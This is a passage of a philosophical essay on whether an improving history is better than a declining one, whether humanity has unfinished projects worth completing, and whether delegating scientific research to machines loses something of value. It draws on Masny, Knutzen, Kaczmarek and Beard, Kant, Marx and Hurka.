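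Masny gives two counterexamples to both accounts. In the first, adapted from Johann Frick, human beings live like mayflies. Each generation lays eggs and vanishes without trace before the next one hatches, so no generation can affect another. In one history of this world, storms and earthquakes become rarer, so each generation fares better than the last. In the other, they become more common, so each generation fares worse. Both accounts imply that the first history is better. Masny thinks the two are equally good, because the order in which unconnected people have good and bad luck doesn't matter.

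In Masny's other case, the generations are connected and share languages, art and science, and only the food changes. In one history, fruit and vegetables start out bland and become delicious over thousands of years, and in the other they start out delicious and become bland. The difference in pleasure may be large, since people can enjoy eating a great deal. Masny still sees no reason to care whether the good meals come in the first millennium or the second.

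Another problem with the pattern account is that it implies 6, 7, 8 is in one way better than 8, 8, 8, because only the first history improves. The two histories differ only in that the earlier periods are worse in the first. A government choosing between these histories could create the valuable pattern just by making people's lives worse, without benefiting anyone. Masny compares this to the *levelling-down objection* to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, making the rich as badly off as the poor improves the world in one respect, even though it helps nobody. Slote's account avoids the problem, since each period in 8, 8, 8 is at least as good as the corresponding one in 6, 7, 8.

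A defender of the pattern account can answer that 6, 7, 8 is better in only one way. With the weights in the table, it is still worse overall (22 against 24), and it would be better overall only if each unit of improvement added more than 1.5. But a small weight doesn't avoid every awkward result. Suppose the people who would have had 2, 5 and 8 in one history would have 3, 6 and 9 in another, which runs 9, 6, 3. Everyone is better off in the second history, but the pattern account still ranks 2, 5, 8 higher, as it does whenever a unit of improvement adds more than 0.25.

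The mayfly example is easier to answer. A defender could say that the valuable pattern is one of human advancement, which requires people to bring the improvement about, and that milder weather and tastier fruit are just luck. Masny considers restrictions like this and calls them ad hoc. He also doubts that Slote or Kamm would want them, given what Kamm says about the lottery. Calling them ad hoc seems too quick, because someone who admires the eradication of smallpox as a trajectory has a reason to exclude the weather, which nobody achieved. But the restriction does change the view, since a pattern that matters only when people produce it owes at least some of its value to what people do.

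### Learning from the past

On David Velleman's *narrative account*, the value of a life depends on how its events are related. He gives learning from a mistake and turning an effort into a success as examples of relations that matter. Suppose two people suffer the same misfortune and are equally well off at every moment, but one learns from the misfortune while the other reads an encyclopedia. Velleman says learning from the misfortune cancels its harm, whereas reading the encyclopedia only offsets it. These relations are more common in lives that improve, so improving lives are usually better.

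The account seems to explain a lot when applied to history. It fits the smallpox campaign, in which later scientists built on Jenner's discovery. It also implies, as Masny believes, that the improving history is no better in the mayfly and food cases, because it contains no more learning from past mistakes, and no more successful effort, than the declining one. He nevertheless rejects the account for three reasons.

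He first describes two histories in which learning plays no part. In *Found Equality*, people are very unequal at first, then happen to discover new resources that mostly benefit the worst off, and gradually become equal. In *Lost Equality*, people are equal at first but neglect their relations with one another until the equality crumbles. Found Equality seems better, though neither history contains more learning or successful effort than the other. Hope can't explain the difference either, because we can suppose that the changes are too slow for anyone to notice.

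A supporter of Velleman could add a further relation to the list to cover this case. Masny replies that the list would then lack a unifying principle. Stubbing your toe one day and enjoying a salad the next are also related events, but the salad doesn't cancel the pain, so we need to know what is special about learning and success. Antti Kauppinen suggests that events gain value when they contribute to merited success in pursuing worthwhile goals. This explains well why learning matters and the salad doesn't, but it doesn't cover Found Equality, because nobody there was pursuing equality. The narrative account therefore seems unable to combine a unifying principle with the right verdict on equality.

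The last objection is the most serious. A person who learns from her own misfortune may cancel its badness. But later generations have learned a great deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, about how ordinary people come to do evil and what collective action can achieve, and this does not cancel the victims' suffering, because they did not benefit from what was learned. Katkov's restriction has the same basis.

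This defeats the claim that learning cancels past suffering, but later success may still add value to earlier work. If one generation dies trying to cure a disease and the next uses its notes to complete the cure, we can believe that the success makes the earlier work more valuable without believing that it makes up for any of the deaths. Jonathan Knutzen's idea of progress-value, the value of bringing a worthwhile project closer to completion, is modest in this way.

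### What a declining history fails to keep

Masny thinks the difference lies in Lost Equality, which is worse because people had a valuable relationship with one another and neglected it. He generalises this into a *conservationist account*, on which an improving history is better than a declining one only when the two differ in how far people have conserved valuable parts of their culture, such as traditions, languages, works of art, relations of equality and shared endeavours. Declining histories usually contain more failures to conserve, and these failures are bad in themselves.

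The account combines two ideas. The first is *conservatism about value*, which G. A. Cohen did most to develop. It holds that we have a reason to keep certain valuable things even when a better replacement is available. If engineers could replace the Golden Gate Bridge with a more impressive one, we would still have some reason to keep the bridge we have. We have no such reason to keep a particular ten-dollar bill when someone offers us another. The reason to keep the bridge applies to everyone, including people who will never see it, but the value of a much better replacement can outweigh it. Whether we have such a reason also depends on the kind of thing. Nobody has a reason to make a firework display last forever, or to preserve the dust on a Picasso.

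This form of conservatism is about what people have reason to do, whereas the puzzle is about which history is better. Masny connects the two by arguing that some acts make the world worse simply by occurring. Larry Temkin and Derek Parfit discuss the view that deception and injustice are bad in this way. Masny says the same of destroying or neglecting valuable things.

On this account, failing to conserve something valuable is bad, but conserving it is not an additional good. If it were, people would have a reason to create things just to conserve them later. Masny compares this to promising. Breaking a promise is bad, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them.

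Masny's account gives the verdicts he wants. The mayflies can't pass anything on, so they can't fail to conserve it, and people can't conserve the pleasure of eating. The account also avoids the levelling-down objection, since making people's lives worse doesn't by itself conserve anything. Masny accepts that a history in which everyone is better off could be worse overall if people in it neglected enough of what is valuable. But he thinks anyone who cares about more than well-being should expect such trade-offs.

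However, the asymmetry also has an odd consequence. People who never achieve equality cannot fail to conserve it, so a history worth 2, 2, 2 is in one respect better than a history worth 8, 5, 2, in which people lose what they had in the first period. Masny can answer that someone who never makes promises never breaks any, but that this hardly shows it is better to have no commitments. The answer is fair, but a defender of the pattern account could give a similar one about the history worth 6, 7, 8.

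On Masny's account, as on Ord's, whether the improving history is better may also depend on what brings humanity to an end. Suppose that the numbers measure only things worth conserving. People in the declining history lose 6 through neglect and have 2 left at the end, while people in the improving history have all 8. If an asteroid then destroys everything, only the people in the declining history have failed to conserve something. If both histories end in a war instead, people are at fault for losing a total of 8 in each, and it is no longer clear that the improving history is better.

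### The Industrial Revolution and the plateau

If destroying valuable ways of life is bad, the Industrial Revolution seems regrettable, yet most people are glad it happened. Masny replies that much of what it swept away, such as illiteracy, malnutrition and feudalism, was not worth keeping. The loss of what was worth keeping could also be outweighed by gains such as the fall in extreme poverty. About 84% of the world's population lived in extreme poverty in 1820, and he puts the figure today at less than 10%. He also says that most people have mixed feelings about the Industrial Revolution, welcoming the end of poverty but regretting what happened to the countryside and to local languages, and his account explains why they feel both.

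Those who favour the pattern account can accept nearly all of this. They too can regret the loss of a language while welcoming the overall rise. They disagree with Masny only about whether the rise has any value beyond that of the better conditions it led to, and people's mixed feelings don't settle that.

A more direct challenge compares improvement with a plateau. Histories worth 5, 5, 5 and 2, 5, 8 have the same total, and neither declines. If the second still seems better, there is apparently something good about improvement, not just something bad about decline. Knutzen objects that conservatism gives no value to positive change as such, so indefinite stasis would be just as good.

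Masny's reply draws on Samuel Scheffler's discussion of attempts to justify severe immigration restrictions as a way of preserving national culture. Scheffler argued that a culture survives only as long as people keep interpreting, applying and modifying it, and that preventing change would destroy it. "Survival is successful change," he wrote. Masny extends the point to particular practices. Conserving the practice of art means protecting people's opportunities to explore new forms as well as old ones, which making more copies of existing paintings would not do. The fight against malaria continues only if people keep looking for new treatments, improving hospitals and teaching prevention. People who conserve such practices properly will usually make things better. If nothing improves for many generations, they have probably neglected something, which is why the plateau seems worse.

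This ingenious answer depends on the word "probably". People on a plateau might pursue medicine with great energy and skill for a thousand years while parasites evolve just fast enough to cancel every gain. These people would have neglected nothing, so Masny's account implies that their history is no worse than one with the same total in which the same effort succeeds and life steadily improves. Many people will think the plateau is worse, and a defender of the pattern account can explain why.

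Lost Equality would be a similar test if the people in it had done everything they could and a drought had ruined them anyway. Masny says that decline due entirely to bad luck is no worse than improvement, but that real declines are seldom like this. He cites Easter Island, where, on Jared Diamond's account, the inhabitants used up their timber partly by erecting nearly a thousand statues, some weighing 75 tons, as rival tribes competed for status. Archaeologists dispute that account, so it only weakly supports a general claim about how societies collapse. For readers who still think that unlucky decline is worse, Masny offers a weaker thesis, that failures of conservation are one of several reasons decline is bad. That thesis is easier to accept, but it allows that a pattern could matter too.

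The choice between these views has practical consequences. Masny imagines a resource called Compound X, which would greatly raise living standards but can't be replaced. People could use most of it now and then decline, or release it slowly and improve until the end. If order didn't matter, either policy would be acceptable. Masny favours the slow release because it leaves later generations enough to maintain what is valuable in their culture, and that takes more than they would need just to survive or have lives worth living. He draws the same conclusion about fossil fuels, fertile soil and a moderate climate.

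### What the accounts imply about machines

Masny's cases suggest how the substitution test would turn out on each account, though he does not discuss machines. Suppose human researchers would have raised the value of history from 2 to 5 to 8, and machines produce the same rise instead.

If only the pattern matters, nothing is lost when machines produce the improvement, because the rise has the same value whether people, machines or the weather caused it. The pattern account also has a strange implication. If a machine could raise everyone to 8 immediately, people would have some reason to release its cures gradually, so that history went 6, 7, 8. That reason might be weak, but acting on it would mean that people fell ill and died during the delay. Those who restrict the account to improvements that people bring about avoid this implication for the machine's cures. They can also say that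 delegation loses something, but they are then largely defending the activity of improving things.

The narrative account requires someone who learns or succeeds. Suppose that doctors have tried for centuries to cure a disease and a machine finally does it. If the machine relied on their records and failed trials, their efforts contributed to the success, just as they would have if later doctors had found the cure. If it used nothing they did, the disease is gone but their efforts played no part in curing it. Learning is harder to delegate. If a machine found the flaw in an old public health policy and corrected it without telling anyone, the mistake would stop but no human would have learned from it. People could still learn the lesson if the machine explained it and they made the effort to understand.

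Medical research and science are shared endeavours of the kind Masny thinks we have reason to conserve. According to conservatism about value, this reason survives even when something better could replace them. On the conservationist account, the test has to involve more than a single cure, because a machine that finds one cure leaves the practice of research intact. If people handed over all research and stopped training scientists, a practice that generations had built up would end, and that might be bad even if the machines did the work better. But it would be bad in only one respect, and saving millions of lives would easily outweigh it. An endeavour can also end without any failure to conserve it. Eradicating smallpox ended the campaign against it, but that was the campaign's purpose.

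Scheffler's view of culture can support either the answer that human research would really have ended or the answer that it would have continued in a changed form. An astronomer from 1900 would barely recognise astronomy today, now that computers point the telescopes and process the images. It is still the same practice, because astronomers decide what to look for and argue about what the images mean. Machines that work as tools or assistants would probably change research in the same way. An agent under human direction might too, as long as people chose the problems and used the answers to decide what to ask next. Insisting that research stay exactly as it was in 2000 would be the mistake that Scheffler attributes to people who want to preserve a culture by preventing it from changing.

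On Scheffler's view, people keep a culture alive by interpreting, applying and modifying it. A language survives when its speakers borrow foreign words, but it does not survive among people if they all stop speaking it, even if a machine still speaks it perfectly. By the same reasoning, human inquiry would end if machines fully replaced people in choosing the questions, finding the answers and judging the results, however much knowledge the machines produced. Masny's account also covers non-human cultures, so inquiry might survive in a machine culture, if machines could have one, but human inquiry would still have ended.

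The change can happen gradually. A laboratory might let a machine design its experiments, then let it choose them, and then stop hiring students. Each step looks like the kind of adaptation that has kept science alive before, so the practice can end without anyone deciding to end it. That would still be a failure of conservation on Masny's view, since he counts negligence and lack of foresight as such failures. The step to resist is the one after which no new people learn to do the work, because the practice can recover from almost any earlier step.

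How much people should give up to prevent the end of human inquiry depends on what they would lose. Masny suggests that failing to conserve something is bad in proportion to its value, so we can't use his account to judge how bad this loss would be until we know how valuable it is for human beings to inquire.

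## Whether humanity has projects it ought to finish

Human inquiry may be valuable partly because it is incomplete. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought something similar about human extinction. In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) held that only the welfare of actual people, present or future, matters, so the happiness someone would have is no reason to create that person. He therefore could not say, as many philosophers do, that extinction would be bad because it would prevent billions of happy lives, but he still wanted humanity to continue. In a passage that Knutzen (2023) takes as a starting point in *Unfinished Business*, Bennett called humanity's past "an exciting story" with long-term endeavours that nobody had yet completed, and said it would be a shame if the story stopped soon. He regarded this as a personal preference and apparently did not offer it as a reason that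 should convince anyone else.

Derek Parfit described a related view at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he asked why the destruction of mankind would be so bad. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost happiness. Others would point to the loss of what Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which are the sciences, the arts, and moral progress towards a just worldwide community. For them, the worst loss would be the highest achievements of these kinds, which were still to come.

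Bennett would disagree with Parfit's second group about a species that had never begun any science, art or moral reform. Its highest achievements would all lie ahead, so it would have a reason to survive according to Parfit's passage. But its extinction would not interrupt any such project, so Bennett's preference would not apply to it. Knutzen follows Bennett and tries to turn his preference into a reason that other people could accept.

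### From preserving a culture to completing its projects

Knutzen reads Bennett as wanting more than the preservation of what people already value, which stasis would also achieve. What human beings will be like in 200 years is a much more interesting question than what chimpanzees will be like, because chimpanzees live much as they have for millions of years, while each human generation builds on what it inherits. Adam Ferguson made the same contrast in 1767, when he wrote that other animals reach all the perfection of their nature within a single life, whereas in human beings the species progresses as well as the individual. Knutzen drops the assumptions that discredited older theories of progress, such as fixed stages, guaranteed improvement and Europe's place at the front, but keeps the idea that some cultural changes would be good and that extinction would prevent them.

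Knutzen then separates moral goods, such as fairness and the absence of exploitation, from nonmoral goods, such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. Moral goods determine how we should treat people if there are any. Parents ought to feed their children, but that is not a reason to have children. Similarly, he says that feeding the hungry may be more important than launching another space probe, but that finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason to keep humanity going and feeding the hungry could not.

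The smallpox campaign fits this distinction well. Human extinction in 1967 would also have ended smallpox, so the wish to be rid of the disease could not have been a reason for humanity to survive. Parfit's just worldwide community is harder to classify. Extinction would end all exploitation, but it would not create a community. Someone who thinks that living together as equals is a good thing, not merely the absence of a wrong, can reasonably count it among the reasons for humanity to continue. Knutzen allows that many goals, including peace and freedom, mix moral and nonmoral elements.

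Even among nonmoral goods, only some belong to projects that people could finish. Knutzen's main example is science, whose goal he describes as the systematic comprehension of nature. Parts of nature may be impossible for anyone, or at least for humans, to understand, but people can still get closer to the goal. Art has no such goal, so it makes sense to ask whether people should go on making it, but not whether they should complete it. Picasso is supposed to have said, after seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Knutzen adds that art may contribute to something that does have a goal, such as understanding human nature better.

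Knutzen therefore distinguishes two kinds of value. *Perpetuation-value* is the value of keeping something good going, with no end point, as when people go on making art or living happy lives. *Progress-value* is the value of completing, or coming closer to completing, a worthwhile project that has a goal. The project has to be worthwhile for some reason other than that somebody started it. Finishing a climb, for example, has progress-value only if reaching the top is worth something, perhaps as an accomplishment. Knutzen claims that it would be good for certain projects already under way to go further, and he allows people to add new ones. He does not claim that people should finish whatever they begin, or that more achievements are always better.

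Whether science has a definite goal is less clear than Knutzen suggests. The smallpox campaign had one, but nobody can say exactly what a complete understanding of nature would be, and each answer tends to raise further questions. Science can still have progress-value, since people can get closer to a goal they will never reach. But if the questions never run out, science is more like art than Knutzen thinks, and much of its value may lie in continuing it.

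### Scientific progress that makes nobody better off

A supporter of the instrumental view could accept everything so far and add that completing science matters only because it would improve people's lives. In a passage from *The Precipice* that Knutzen quotes, Toby Ord leans toward this view when he describes the new art, games and ideas that lie ahead and then sums up this progress in terms of quality of life. Knutzen thinks it is natural, even attractive, to reduce the value of such progress to its effect on quality of life, but that there is a plausible alternative.

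Knutzen stipulates that future people are exactly as well off whether or not science progresses. In one future they find a single theory of all the physical forces and learn how common intelligent life is in the universe, and in the other they don't. He finds the first future more meaningful, and says he doesn't need to know how well off anyone is to judge this.

Knutzen also considers choices in which meaning and welfare conflict. To put figures on one of them, suppose that each century of human history contains 10 units of welfare. Humanity can either last 100 centuries with little cultural development, for a total of 1,000 units, or last 60 centuries and reach its full potential, for a total of 600. If choosing the shorter future can be rational, as he suggests, the reason can't be that it contains more welfare.

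The stipulation is hard to keep to, because on many accounts of welfare, understanding the universe is part of what makes a life go well. If people in the first future understand more and are still no better off, then on these accounts they must be missing something else, such as friendship or health. Once we make that explicit, the first future looks less obviously preferable. The case avoids this problem if the knowledge makes no difference to anyone's welfare, but then supporters of the instrumental view will say that the knowledge has no value. Knutzen has shown that a meaningful future and a happy one are different ideas, but whether the difference gives anyone a reason to act still depends on a judgement about the case. He also admits that welfare might almost always outweigh meaning.

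### Lights that nobody sees

Knutzen himself raises the most natural objection. A chain of people holding lights could form a pattern that would be beautiful from space. If nobody will ever see it from there, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it, the exercise is pointless. Scientific progress that makes nobody's life better may be equally pointless, a pattern spread over time instead of space.

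He replies that anyone who calls progress pointless unless it improves welfare is assuming the view in dispute. That is fair, but it could not persuade anyone who holds that view. His better reply is that people organise science around something they value, take part in it, find meaning in it and care how it turns out, and none of this is true of the lights. One could add that a pattern of lights can exist unseen, but science aims at understanding nature, which requires somebody who understands it. In a footnote Knutzen makes a similar point about meaning, suggesting that a collective project may need enough of its participants, though not all, to find it meaningful.

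A reviewer of Knutzen's paper asked whose business is unfinished. For much of its history science belonged to privileged classes in a few cultures, and people sometimes pursued it at the expense of other people's worthwhile projects. The word "humanity" doesn't help much, because, as the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’*, philosophers use it in many senses. Knutzen answers that he uses "humanity's business" as a placeholder for all human business of the right kind. In his view, it can be bad for extinction to cut a project short even if the project doesn't belong to everyone, and science is at least meant to be open to all. When worthwhile projects conflict, he says, deciding between them is a question of justice.

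That is enough to support a claim about what would be good, but not to show that people ought to pay for the work. A farmer who never agreed to the project may be glad that somebody will complete physics one day and still object to a tax for a particle accelerator. Knutzen claims only that there is some reason to continue such projects, and that other reasons can outweigh it.

### Whether a history can be meaningful as a life can

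Michal Masny, whose conservationist account explains why declining histories seem worse, replies to Knutzen in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (2025). He asks what would follow if a history were meaningful in the way that an individual life is. He adopts Susan Wolf's view that meaning in an individual life comes from "actively engaging in projects of worth". The person must care about the project and work on it, not just admire it, and the project must really be valuable. Knutzen appears to have this account in mind too.

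Wolf includes projects that nobody could finish. If collective meaning is similar, humanity can find it in art and moral work as well as in science. For example, most countries have outlawed slavery, but people still practise it in secret, and even upholding the laws takes continual effort. Masny concludes that some of our reasons to continue would never run out, whereas Knutzen's reasons end once the relevant projects are complete.

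Wolf thinks that someone who drifts through life in "hazy passivity" has a reason to find something worth doing. By analogy, a humanity without science, art or moral effort would have a reason to begin them, and so a reason to survive long enough to do so. On Knutzen's account, such a humanity would have nothing to complete, so its extinction would not be bad in this way. He concedes that this looks implausible, but replies that his is only one of several reasons why extinction would be bad, and that the others can cover such cases.

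Finally, Masny denies that the length of humanity's history matters in itself. Knutzen objects that if only total welfare counts, a universe with one huge generation could be better than one with a trillion generations. Masny imagines two futures in which the same number of people, billions in each, complete science with the same great effort and collaboration. It takes them fifty years in one future and five thousand in the other. He thinks the two are equally meaningful, and that we normally expect a longer history to be more meaningful only because science takes time.

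If Masny is right, Knutzen must either accept the analogy, and with it that the reasons he describes are only some of those that meaning gives us, or reject it and argue separately that histories can be meaningful.

Knutzen's view has some plausibility even in the individual case. Suppose a lexicographer has spent ten years on a dictionary of a dying language, and her neighbour has no project. Both have a reason to do something meaningful, but the lexicographer seems to have a further reason to finish this dictionary, and Wolf's account doesn't obviously explain that reason. A sceptic will answer that a half-finished dictionary needs less work before it is useful, so anybody with the right skills has the same reason to finish it. To rule out this explanation, suppose the neighbour could complete the dictionary just as easily. If the lexicographer still has more reason to finish it, that must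 be because of the ten years she has already spent.

### Whether we owe it to past people

If past work can give someone a reason to continue, what earlier generations did may give later ones a reason too. On some moral theories, an act is wrong only if it wrongs somebody, so letting humanity end would apparently not be wrong if everyone alive agreed to it. *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (Kaczmarek and Beard, 2020) argues that this would wrong our forebears, who gave up life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity.

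Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a transplant. Michael has no duty to help Jeff, a stranger, but gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. He seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift. They generalise that if someone goes beyond their duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the other person wrongs them by failing to promote that good. They call this the Unfinished Business Account, although it differs from Knutzen's view. They appeal to what past people gave up, while Knutzen, who is sceptical of duties to the past, sets such duties aside and appeals to the worth of the goal.

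In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns doubted that the value of continuing civilisation counts as a moral reason. She took a contractualist approach, which judges acts by whether people could reasonably object to them, and concluded that only the suffering, deaths and psychological trauma of existing people could make extinction wrong. In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), her reply to Kaczmarek and Beard, she objects that it is ambiguous what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that their argument assumes, without support, that bringing people into existence can benefit them.

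Finneron-Burns also denies that people who waste such gifts betray anyone's trust. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, report her example of someone who gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children. The neighbours renovate their kitchen instead. She thinks they betrayed no trust, because trust requires an agreement and they never made one. We also could not have made an agreement with people who died before we were born.

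Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray a trust, because the giver trusted them to respond to moral reasons, and such trust needs no agreement. But the betrayal may be justified if the neighbours badly wanted a change of life. They reply to the charge of ambiguity that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so nobody has to find the point at which its benefits are fully realised. Whether we have an obligation depends on how much difference we would make to the worth of the sacrifice, how much we would have to give up, and whether we are disposed to bear such burdens anyway. They say we should secure benefits to future people for the sake of the people who made the sacrifices. They add that most of us are grateful to those who averted nuclear war during the Cold War. Many of us would not exist if the war had happened, so this gratitude is hard to explain unless existence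 can be good for us.

The answer about future people is persuasive, but the answer about trust is less so. Jeff accepted the liver and so plausibly took on some responsibility for looking after it, whereas we never accepted the sacrifices of the dead and could not have refused them. If someone leaves an unwanted fortune on a stranger's doorstep, the stranger does not obviously owe anything. The argument works best when we can keep up the benefits of a sacrifice with little effort, such as by continuing to teach medicine that people risked their lives to discover.

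Kaczmarek and Beard's argument gives little reason to insist that humans finish these projects themselves. If a doctor died testing a vaccine because she wanted to rid the world of a disease, her sacrifice becomes more worthwhile when the disease disappears, whoever completes the work. If people insisted on doing the work themselves and took fifty years longer, her sacrifice would achieve less. The exceptions are sacrifices made so that people could do something for themselves. For example, some people died so that their descendants could vote, and an efficient administration would not fulfil that purpose if their descendants had no vote.

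### A machine in the relay

Knutzen compares collective achievement to a relay race, in which only the last runner crosses the line but the whole team wins. If the race lasted several lifetimes, runners who died long before the finish would be as vital as the last one, and they would share in the victory although they never learned of it. In the same way, one person sets foot on the moon and many share the achievement. Knutzen warns that it would be narcissistic to look at everything humanity might achieve and care mainly about one's own small contribution.

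It follows that replacing one human runner with another loses nothing. Knutzen makes this point when he says scientific progress means that "some future human beings carry the baton forward", whoever they are. He does not discuss machines, and he may say "human" only because his subject is human extinction. Any conclusion about machines is therefore an inference from his account.

Suppose that an alien civilisation completed science a million years ago and never contacted us. Human science would seem just as unfinished, so its goal can't just be that a correct theory should exist somewhere. Knutzen says that it would be wonderful to *possess* systematic comprehension of nature, and that reaching it would be an awesome achievement. In this case, only the aliens have the comprehension and the achievement. If they sent us their textbooks and we learned to understand them, we would possess the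 comprehension, but most of the achievement would still be theirs.

A machine might be part of the team's equipment, a member of the team or a rival, depending on who set the goal, who directs the work and whether people can use the result.

| What the machine does | Who set the goal | Who directs the work | Can people take up the result? | Its place in the relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records images where astronomers point it | People | People | Yes | Equipment |
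| Solves a problem that researchers chose and explains the solution | People | People, leaving the method to the machine | Yes | Equipment or team member |
| Solves the same problem with a theory nobody can follow | People | The machine | No | A runner who never hands over the baton |
| Studies nature for purposes of its own | The machine | The machine | Perhaps | Rival |

The machine in the second row is a team member if it can share the team's aim, and equipment otherwise. Running shoes, unlike a runner, cannot win a race. But this distinction mostly affects who deserves credit. Either way, the baton moves forward and people can carry it further. If the machine builds on the earlier runners' work, they share in the success too, like the doctors whose records helped a machine find a cure.

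The rules of a real relay require the runners to run, so a team whose last runner rides a motorcycle has not won. The goal of science has no such rule, and nobody thinks astronomers cheat by using telescopes. So anyone who says that a machine's discovery doesn't count as scientific progress has to show that the goal of science includes human beings working things out, as the goal of a race includes running. Some people may have that goal, but Knutzen describes a different one.

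Science also differs from a race in that people could still reach the goal after a rival does, by studying the rival's results and coming to understand nature themselves. So being able to understand the result matters more than setting the goal or directing the work. If a machine follows human instructions exactly and produces a theory that no person can understand, the theory may be very useful, but it doesn't add to human understanding. A theory that nobody even reads is comparable to the example of the lights that nobody sees.

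### Finishing early

Knutzen says that progress-value is bounded. Welfare can in principle increase forever, but people can't make a completed project more complete. He accepts that if humanity had finished every worthwhile project with a goal, this reason to regret extinction would no longer apply. He does not consider what would happen if machines brought humanity to that point quickly.

Progress-value favours finishing sooner. Suppose that completing the rest of science is worth 60 units, that partial progress is worth nothing, and that unaided humanity has a 50% chance of surviving long enough to finish. The expected value is 30. If machines could finish within a decade and explain everything to people, with a 95% chance of success, the expected value would be 57. These figures are invented, but machines raise the expected value whenever they make people more likely to reach the goal.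 Someone who cares only about completing the project should therefore welcome them, unless they make extinction more likely or make it less likely that people will ever understand the results.

After that decade, people could gain no more progress-value from science. The value already gained would remain, just as a cathedral is still worth having after the builders leave. People would have to go on teaching and learning the completed science to keep their comprehension of nature, and doing so would have perpetuation-value. They could also start other projects with goals, but if machines finished those just as fast, people would soon run out again. Their lives still need not be empty. Knutzen imagines humanity reaching a point, a million years from now, beyond which no significant cultural development is possible, and thinks people might still find plenty of meaning in friendship, in art and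 in contemplating the quantum world.

Masny considers the fifty-year and five-thousand-year futures equally meaningful because billions of people put the same effort into each. If machines finished science in fifty years while most people watched, the short future would contain far less human engagement, and on his view it would probably be less meaningful for that reason, not because of its speed. He allows that many small steps might make a history more meaningful than one giant leap, but that preference for evenness would count equally against a sudden leap by human scientists.

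A researcher might learn that machines will complete her field next year and explain every answer to her, and still be sorry. She can't be sorry about missing the goal, because she will soon have the answers. She must have valued the work for some other reason, perhaps because it exercised her abilities or because the discoveries would have been partly her own.

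## Human abilities and achievements

*Perfectionism* is the view that developing and exercising certain central capacities, above all the capacity to reason, is good in itself. If perfectionists are right, a researcher's years of work were good partly because she was using her mind well, and this would be true even if she had found very little. If machines complete her field, she will still use her mind to follow their explanations, but probably much less. That gives her a better reason to be sorry than pride or worry about what to do with her time.

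### From Kant to modern perfectionism

In "Idea for a Universal History", Kant holds that human capacities, above all reason, develop fully only in the species as a whole. Because reason doesn't work by instinct, developing it takes more practice, teaching and failed attempts than fit into one lifetime, so each generation has to pass on what it has learned.

Kant also wrote in the essay that nature wants human beings to have no happiness or perfection except what they have obtained for themselves through their own reason. As evidence, he pointed out that nature gave them hands instead of horns or claws, and left them to invent their own food, shelter and defences. Nature seemed to him to care more about their rational self-esteem than about their comfort. Few philosophers now think that nature wants anything, but part of the claim doesn't depend on that assumption. If the good is a developed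 human reason, nobody can receive it ready-made. Machine proofs would not develop human reason until people studied them.

Karl Marx looked for the same good in ordinary work. In his 1844 notes on the economist James Mill, he imagined people producing things "as human beings" instead of for exchange. The maker would enjoy expressing her individuality in what she made. When someone used it, she would have the satisfaction of meeting that person's need, and the user would recognise her for it. On this view, a baker replaced by a machine loses both the exercise of her skill and a relationship with the people who eat her bread. Baking at home for nobody in particular would restore only the exercise of her skill. Still, Marx did not conclude that people should keep every job. In the third volume of *Capital*, he said that the free development of human powers begins where necessary labour ends,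 and that it requires a shorter working day, which machines could help bring about.

Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993), the fullest modern statement of this view, holds that the best life develops the properties that make up human nature. Every human being is also identical to itself and takes up space, but nobody could live well by perfecting those properties, so Hurka counts only the essential properties that human beings have as living things. He thinks this leaves the human body and two kinds of rationality. Theoretical rationality is the ability to form well-grounded beliefs, and practical rationality is the ability to form intentions and carry them out. Complex, far-reaching goals exercise practical rationality more than simple ones, so running a vaccination campaign for ten years is worth more in this respect than making a sandwich.

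### Exercise that nobody can delegate

According to perfectionism, it is good for a person to exercise her own capacities. If a machine does a task for her, she doesn't exercise them on that task. The machine's work may have some value of its own, but it doesn't exercise her capacities any more than a neighbour's run does. Delegating the task therefore loses something of value, even if the machine's results are perfect.

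For someone who runs only for his health, a pill with the same effects might be a good substitute. But if a pill gave a mathematician all the skill and knowledge she would have gained from ten years of work, perfectionists would still say she had missed ten years of thinking hard about mathematics.

This argument is sound if perfectionism is true, but it doesn't show that a person must exercise her capacities on any particular task. Before electronic computers, astronomers employed people to do long calculations by hand, and those people used their minds all day. Electronic computers ended that exercise, but a mathematician who no longer has to calculate can spend the time on harder problems. The argument also doesn't show how much exercising our capacities is worth compared with the lives that a faster machine would save.

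Even if machines took over all our work, people could still reason for themselves. A mathematician could leave the machine's proof unread and look for her own. But nobody would need her proof, so she would lose the knowledge that her work meets someone else's need, which Marx thought important.

### Which capacities count

Hurka's theory relies on human nature to identify the valuable capacities, but Philip Kitcher argues in *Essence and Perfection* (1999) that it can't. If perfectionists describe human nature without value judgements, they have no guarantee that the description will include reasoning and exclude trivial or nasty traits. If they use value judgements to choose among the traits, those judgements already determine which capacities count as valuable, and the appeal to human nature adds nothing. Biology is not much help, since members of a species vary and evolution can change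 almost any trait they share.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns similarly says that what we take humanity to mean often depends on what we value about humans. This is harmless when we are deciding whether humanity has gone extinct, but it is a problem for Hurka, who wants facts about human beings to explain why some capacities are valuable.

A perfectionist can give up the appeal to human nature and claim only that reasoning is valuable. Many people will find this more convincing than the theory about essences. But it makes it harder to defend the view that humans should do the advancing. If reasoning is good wherever it occurs, a machine that reasons better than a person might add more of that good to the world, and replacing human researchers could be an improvement even by perfectionist standards.

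In *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Clifton gives a reason to resist that step. He examines the view that postponing extinction matters because it keeps rational activity going. Critics of utilitarianism often say that we have reason to make people happy, but no reason to make happy people. Clifton argues that the parallel objection to the rational activity view is even harder to answer, because we have reason to make people rational but no reason to make rational people. A teacher has a reason to help the children in her class think clearly, but no reason of that kind to want more children in the world.

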